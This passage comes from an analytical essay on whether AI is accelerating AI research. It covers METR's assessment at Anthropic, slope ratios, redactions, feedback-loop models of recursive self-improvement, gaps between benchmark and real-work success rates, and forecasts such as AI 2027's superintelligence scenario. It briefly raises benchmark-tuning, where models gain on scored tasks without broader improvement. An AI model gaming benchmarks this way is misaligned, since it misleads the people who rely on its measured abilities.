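The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If a company that normally gains 14 points a year gains only 10 for a while and then recovers, the ratio of its later rate to its earlier one is 1.4. Catching up with competitors has a similar effect. A company that starts 7 points behind a frontier rising by 14 points a year, and draws level in a year, has gained 21 points. If it previously gained 14 points a year, as the frontier did, its ratio is 1.5 even though the frontier has not sped up. Catching up cannot explain gains the company makes after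 it takes the lead.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was very close to the invented outlier. Anthropic measures its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A line through eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

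The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the line, which is within the error. Anthropic noted that it had no direct effect on the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. In the spring of 2026, the ratio therefore did not directly reflect the best available evidence that the old trend was continuing.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists several explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, and a single data point should barely change the best estimate of the trend. Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index and may have caught up. Or it may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount in one round. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. An increase like that brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every few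 months.

Todd also suggested a test on METR's chart, where an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos Preview would mean six months of progress in two months. METR later estimated the horizon at about 4 hours, a little over half a doubling short. Estimates of horizons that long are noisy, so this is only mild evidence that the jump was smaller than it looked on the AECI.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Anthropic withheld the details, so outsiders can't check this account, but a company that wanted to advertise AI-driven research would have little reason to deny that AI had helped significantly. Mythos Preview alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, and even weaker evidence that AI caused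 one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's later models provided a better test, but most of them were unreleased. METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the first outside study to include them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

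The researchers also had benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, headcounts, code output, and records of spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main public measurement is a slope ratio. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on which models and methods the analyst chooses:

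| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card, the technical report published with the model, because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

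The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

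Comparing totals leads to the same conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. A steady 13.6 points a year plus one Mythos-sized step of 5.8 would have given Anthropic 19.4 points, or about 1.4 years' worth of progress. If the earlier rate was roughly 13.6, a single step can't account for two years' worth. Two or three such steps could, and a year is too short to distinguish a run of steps from a faster steady rate.

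METR's overall figure of about 2 is a judgment, not the output of a formula. Most of the project's staff reached it after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained. They had doubted there would be a large acceleration, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends on growing compute. Their judgment covers well-specified tasks, where the goal is fully stated and results are quick to check. METR was less sure what the acceleration means for broader, vaguer work.

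### Why 1.9 may be too high or too low

METR's ratio of 1.4 with all developers included is the most important challenge to the estimate. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its own record may be the better guide. Only the second explanation supports the estimate, and the published ratios aren't enough to tell which is right.

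Progress across the wider industry has also been steadier than Anthropic's. Multiplying Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year by 1.9 gives about 26. That is well above the recent rate of 14 on Epoch AI's index and the 16.4 that OpenAI reports for its own models.

The comparison is rough because the indexes differ, but it challenges the view that AI assistance doubles the pace of research in general. OpenAI's researchers also use strong models, yet OpenAI's figures show nothing like a doubling. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or some of its gain may have come from catching up. Naam prefers the second explanation for the public models, but it works less well for the newest internal ones, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as better than any model the public has seen.

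METR gives reasons its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed for, and the AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers. That concentration would not change the ratio if it inflated progress equally in both periods, but it would raise the ratio if Anthropic's recent methods help especially with such tasks.

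METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, and a single slope for the whole year would average this faster growth with the slower months before it. METR also saw signs that the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Further automation of research could raise the pace again.

Anthropic's scores are probably rising faster than they were. Every ratio in the table is above 1, and METR's inside view made its staff more confident. How much faster the scores are rising is much less certain, though a ratio of 1.4 would be compatible with both the all-developer figure and METR's range.

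### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute growth could still account for a large part of Anthropic's progress. If the company increased its training compute fourfold every year both before and after October 2025, that growth would contribute equally to the old and new slopes, so it would not explain the change in pace.

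For this reason, the popular objection about spending on compute does not address METR's claim. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who objected to the redacted report's lack of rigour, or argued that spending on compute seems to be driving Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That spending may well explain much of the rise in capability. But to explain the acceleration too, it would have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, and training compute did not.

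Labs also spend money on compute for experiments, not just for the final training run, and AI agents use a great deal of compute while they work. If a lab doubles its output by paying for millions of hours of agent work, AI and increased spending both caused the gain. The two explanations lead to different expectations, however, because an acceleration that depends on rising spending will end when the budget stops growing.

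### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the extra progress. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old rate and other causes 0.2, so without AI, Anthropic would still be improving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace is really only 1.3 times the old rate, the same 80% means that AI has added about a quarter of the old rate.

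The estimate also applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. AI's share of the year's total extra progress was therefore probably below 80%.

METR reached the number partly by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a large new data source or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not sustained it. One breakthrough produces a single jump. Progress stays faster only if some input keeps growing, and Anthropic's use of AI did keep growing. However, this reasoning works only if METR considered every alternative, and it had no comparable company without AI to measure against.

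The direct evidence is weaker. In informal Slack polls, company staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae says METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's 2025 trial is another reason for caution, because developers in it felt faster while working more slowly.

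Code output gives a second estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

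Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction and asks how much faster researchers would have to be to double Anthropic's overall pace. Capability grows through training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the entire acceleration. With s as the share of earlier growth that came from compute, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

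m = (r − s) / (1 − s)

For a doubling (r = 2), m is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of earlier growth and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of new discoveries grows with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast without extra compute, the company needs four to nine times as much labour. Later improvements are also harder to find than earlier ones, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the faster pace. She settles on roughly a tenfold speed-up of researchers, close to the staff's own figure of 12.

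The agreement doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because Cotra assumes a doubling due mainly to AI, calculates what must follow, and compares the result with polls that METR hardly trusts. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed ratio. With r = 1.3, the same formula gives an m of about 1.5 to 1.6. Labour would then need to increase only 2 to 2.6 times, before allowing for harder discoveries, and the staff's 12 would be far too high.

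The square-root assumption also matters. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that labour and research compute are *gross complements*, meaning that a shortage of one strictly limits what more of the other can achieve. A team that can run only ten experiments a week gains little from having a thousand ideas instead of a hundred. If experiment compute were that scarce, even a tenfold increase in labour might not double the pace of progress. METR saw no sign of a serious limit of this kind over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

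### What Anthropic's redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

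The public can see the AECI ratio, its interval and some of the survey results. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, the analysis of possible limits on further progress, and the more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate AI's share or test whether METR overlooked another cause. They might not be able to settle these questions even with the missing evidence, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

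Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", which could add detail but won't be an independent check.

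There is some reason to think METR's judgment was independent of Anthropic's. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

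Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, progress may not keep getting faster. Better AI may speed up research once and leave it at the higher pace, or each improvement may produce a larger one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the difference as a set of feedback loops. A loop's strength is the product of its *elasticities*, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

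This example of a feedback loop uses invented numbers. A 1% improvement in capability makes researchers 2% more productive. Each 1% of extra productivity improves training methods by 0.5%, and each 1% improvement in methods raises capability by 0.5%. Multiplying these effects gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so each gain in capability leads to a further gain half as large. An initial improvement of 10% brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%.

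This loop doubles the effect of every improvement, but if human researchers and compute stopped contributing, the gains would shrink to almost nothing within a few rounds. If AI made researchers 4% more productive instead of 2%, the product would be 1 and the gains would no longer shrink. If the product were above 1, each round of gains would be larger than the last until some link in the loop weakened.

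Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that today's loops are too weak to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. Their paper dates from September 2026, before METR had finished its work at Anthropic, so the calculation doesn't include METR's findings. They also warn that AI could become better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at broader, economically valuable tasks. A loop confined to such benchmarks could keep raising the AECI with much less effect on other work.

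*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another when the number is above 1. In this model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before the scores show any acceleration. Therefore, neither METR's ratio of 1.9 nor OpenAI's steadier rate can show whether a company is above or below 1.

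The threshold, a loop strength of 1, also differs from full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. But a loop with humans in it can exceed 1 if the assistance is effective enough, and a fully automated loop can fall below 1 if new ideas become hard to find.

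To estimate the strength of the loop, researchers would need to know how much each new model speeds up research, how much of that benefit carries over to its successor, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. METR saw internal data on some of these, but the public has only one year of faster scores. Cotra's point about harder discoveries suggests watching whether Anthropic keeps its present pace. If AI's help to researchers stops growing, that pace should fall back towards its old rate, so even holding it for another year would require AI to contribute more than it does now.

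## Checking for improvement outside the tests

Anthropic's faster pace is measured on benchmarks, and a company can raise benchmark scores without making its models much more useful. To establish visible improvement, an analyst has to find the same rise in work that wasn't chosen for being easy to score, at a success rate users can rely on.

Test tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly favour AI. Witkin quotes several that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgments. None of the tasks involves other AI agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and very few are unforgiving of mistakes. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

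The choice of tasks can also affect the measured rate. In January, METR explained that its staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Such a suite leaves out most of the work that models won't make progress on for a decade, so scores on it probably rise faster than they would on a random sample of work. Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, while its horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours.

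### Success rates that users can rely on

Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and he objects that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address it at all. A commenter on his post thought 50% reliability could be very useful when a person reviews each result and throws away the failures, but disastrous when results go straight to customers.

Whether 50% is good enough depends largely on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking its result takes c hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch, the average time per task is

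c + (1 − p)T

The model saves time whenever c is less than pT. For a 4-hour task, the check has to take less than 2 hours at 50% success, or less than 3 hours 12 minutes at 80%. If a programmer can check the result in a few minutes by running it, a model with a 50% success rate cuts the work nearly in half. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even a model with an 80% success rate saves no time.

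Real-world checks also miss some failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents frequently need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. A fair comparison needs both figures from the same task suite, because GPT-5's 50% horizon grew by 55% when METR switched to its newer suite. The figures below, which tdko and The Decoder reported, come from the original suite.

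| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled in seven months, a doubling time of about four and a half months. The 80% horizon rose by only about a third, a doubling time of about 17 months. A user who needed 80% reliability would have noticed little improvement, even though new models kept setting records on METR's chart. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew because success fell more gradually with task length for Claude Opus 4.5 than for o3. Claude Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks but still failed some fairly short ones. METR's fitting program made all curves slightly too shallow at the time, so the true ratios were probably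 somewhat smaller.

The 80% horizon then caught up, with Claude Mythos Preview reaching about 4 hours in early 2026, nine times Claude Opus 4.5's figure. METR had changed suites in between, but that change had not moved any model's 50% horizon by close to a factor of nine. Marcus himself says the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart, at a much lower level. His objection is therefore strong against reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do 16-hour jobs reliably, but weaker against the long-run trend, which appears at both success rates even though the two horizons can diverge for most of a year.

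Marcus also notes that nobody has data on horizons at 95% or 99% success. Extending Mythos Preview's curve gives a rough estimate. If its horizon is 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, making tasks four times shorter raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. At the same slope, 95% success (odds of 19:1) would require tasks 19 times shorter than 16 hours, or about 50 minutes, and 99% would require tasks of about 10 minutes. These are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks in the suite would be enough to make any measurement of these horizons unreliable.

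### Work that calls for judgment

The tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the developer needs a quick way to recognise success. Code and mathematics can be checked quickly, but a good choice of new research direction may take months to produce results. Gains in coding might therefore carry over only partly to research judgment.

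METR's November 2026 tests included tasks of this harder kind. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations from the design task useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the bar is lower than actual usefulness, or if the first covers mainly older models. Either way, the models got better at designing evaluations, but it is unclear whether the best of them can produce one that METR would want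 to use.

Grades like these can show whether models are improving but not how fast, since nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above". Researchers' standards may also drift over a year. To guard against this, the same people could score a mix of old and new designs without knowing which model produced each one. The philosophy result compares AI with people, so it shows a level of ability but not a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

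OpenAI researchers' accounts of where the ideas behind their models came from are another kind of evidence about judgment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the ideas they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another reported coming up with the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

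For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small group, and two releases a couple of months apart are too few to show a trend. But the recollections suggest that AI had only recently begun to contribute ideas, and only in part of the work, at a time when the same company's agents were already doing many routine tasks alone.

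METR has also tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a real project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Success is easy to measure, but finding an improvement takes ingenuity. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the program, which was already highly optimised, and up to $10,000 per run to improve it.

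The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

METR estimates that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, a 1.5% gain would take about $3,750 of human work, so a run that spent its full $10,000 on it would cost more than twice as much. METR calls the human figure very uncertain. If it averages easy early improvements with hard late ones, the comparison is too harsh on the models, which started from a program that was already difficult to improve. The change between model generations is more informative than the price. Earlier models made no gain, while later ones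 made a small real gain on work that people were already doing for their own reasons.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's success rates cover tasks that its own researchers, rather than benchmark designers, chose to give to agents. The estimated rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, alongside the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what the researchers delegate.

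This could matter a great deal because success varies widely between types of work. OpenAI's agents had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

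An invented example with only two types of task shows how a change of mix can inflate a trend:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, share of all tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Success at monitoring | 60% | 75% |
| Success at coding | 15% | 27% |
| Overall success | 24% | 46% |

The agents improved at both types of work, but staff also gave them more of the easier type. To separate the two effects, an analyst can apply October's success rates to March's mix of work, which gives 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 27% = 36.6%. Better agents account for 12.6 points of the rise and the new mix for the other 9.6. A success rate calculated with a fixed mix is therefore a better measure of capability than the overall rate.

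The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise at OpenAI. If the agents hadn't improved and October's success rates for monitoring and serving code had applied all year, staff would have had to go from assigning only serving code to assigning monitoring code about 39% of the time to raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%. Researchers may also have handed over vaguer and harder tasks as they came to trust their agents more, which would hide some of the improvement.

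Some claims about real work are hard to judge because they come without a success rate. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, on tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The definition includes no required success rate. In October, by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

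### How far real work lags behind the tests

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares company data with METR's horizons at 80% success. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and 6 hours for Google (41 times longer). Anthropic has published no comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

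Naam's 16 minutes is longer than OpenAI's own figure because he adjusts for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give agents, and for failures in the tools that agents use. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, for example, a success rate of 72% on all of them would mean 80% on the rest. The adjusted 80% horizon would then be the task length at which the raw success rate is 72%, which is longer than the length at which it is 80%. Naam finds that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

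Part of the remaining gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long a task would take their own researchers, a 9-hour task by METR's measure might take less than one hour by theirs. Correcting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4. But ten is the top of the range, and with a factor of five the agents would still do seven or eight times worse than their index scores imply.

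If the gap between the tests and real work stays the same, abilities only appear later in real work, which affects forecast dates. If the gap is growing, improvement is also slower in real work than on the tests. Naam argues that it is growing quickly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The success rates OpenAI published give some support to this, but the result depends on the chosen success rate. As a rough calculation, take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks (the geometric middles of their ranges) and draw METR's S-curve through the two points for each month:

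| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's real work, the time horizon at 50% success grew somewhat more slowly than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would imply, and the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. The 80% horizon lagged because, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, success rose more in log-odds on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

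The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. This calculation's 16 minutes agrees with Naam's figure partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. He also had OpenAI's monthly success rates, which are a fuller record than two groups of tasks at two dates.

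Even so, his evidence for a growing gap covers only four months at one company. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to tell whether its gap is growing. At METR's recent pace, horizons would slightly more than double in four months, so the dispute over growth is about whether OpenAI's horizon missed roughly one doubling. A change in the assigned tasks could explain much of that shortfall. The evidence that there is a large gap at 80% success is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

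OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### More use and better models

OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents are more dramatic than its success rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, more than double September's figure. Infobae reports that the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

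This growth doesn't by itself show that the models improved. A researcher who learns to run 16 agents at once instead of one uses 16 times as much agent work with the same model. Better models probably encouraged some of the increase, but habit, larger budgets and better tools for managing several agents may have contributed too. Rising success rates on a fixed mix of tasks would show better capability, whereas increases in spending and running time show wider use.

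Surveys of users have a similar weakness. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another, staff said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. Those are strong preferences, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial also valued AI tools that were slowing them down.

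More research activity doesn't necessarily bring proportionally more progress, either. OpenAI's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but in September the company cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks. For example, an agent might write the code for an experiment in an hour, but the experiment could still take a week to run.

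### Trials of developers' productivity

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people without relying on their impressions. METR has experienced open-source developers list the tasks they intend to do, randomly allows or forbids AI on each one, and compares how long the two groups of tasks take. In the first trial, which used tools from early 2025, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

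METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time returning developers spent on tasks by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, who worked on a more varied set of projects, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

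Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, and METR considers both unreliable. By late 2025 many developers refused to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

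Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to 2. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. The bias in METR's estimates is probably smaller, since the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. METR still expects its estimates to be lower bounds on the true speed-up.

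It is harder to tell which way some of the problems bias the results. Developers who let an agent run while they worked on something else had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. Some didn't finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others said the quality of their code differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time might not have produced equally good work.

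METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, and that the effect had grown since the first trial, but it describes its data as very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Even a reliably measured increase would have several causes. Developers had moved to agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which do more of the work unaided, and had learned which tasks suited these tools. Better models are one reason the tools became more useful, but the trial never compared an old model with a new one.

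METR has considered shorter trials that pay developers more, and experiments in which every developer gets the same tasks. With fixed tasks, developers couldn't hold back the ones where AI helps most, and METR could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see whether the benefit was rising. But its researchers would have to choose the tasks and avoid picking only those that are easy to specify and score.

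## Turning a trend into a forecast

A trend line ends at the newest model. Anyone who extrapolates from it adds at least four premises to the measurements:

- The curve keeps its shape.
- Whatever has driven the rise keeps driving it.
- The measure means the same thing at values no system has reached yet.
- Some value of the measure corresponds to the event in the forecast.

Past measurements give some support to the premise about shape, at least for the near future, and hardly any to the rest.

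### The date of a month-long horizon

METR's original study extended its line to a horizon of one month of work, which it counted as 167 hours. At the long-run pace, models would get there in about 2030. Forecasters in late 2026 can start from a much higher value. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours, as Naam reports. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes

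log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.06 doublings

That would take 183 days with METR's doubling time of 89 days, 227 days with the 110 days that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, and 427 days with a long-run doubling time of 207 days.

The 40-hour horizon is Todd's conversion from index scores, not a measurement, and the models that link the two scales had much shorter horizons. METR's highest measurement on its older suite, under its usual scoring, was at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A month of work is 3.38 doublings from 16 hours.

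| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 110 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours in November 2026 | May 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 16 hours in April 2026 | February 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |

At the two faster rates, the lower starting value gives the earlier date because it is seven months older. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in April and horizons double every 110 days, the best model in November should have a horizon of about 67 hours, well above Todd's estimate. A forecaster who mistakenly counts from 16 hours in November adds 1.3 doublings, or four to nine months, to the forecast.

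The table treats both starting values as 50% horizons. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, so the 80% horizon would reach a month of work 2 to 2.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, that adds seven to nine months.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. An accompanying chart projected that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take people more than a year.

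The group later built the AI Futures Model, which forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses horizons to set how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates when a company will have that much, rather than simply extending METR's line to a date.

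Forecasters still have to choose the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his requirement from 3 years of work at 80% success to 1 year because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this alone would bring a simple extrapolation forward by about six months.

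He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had moved to its newer suite. With these changes and newer models' results, his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The date depends even more on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Let the first doubling take T months and each later one take g times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

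T × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

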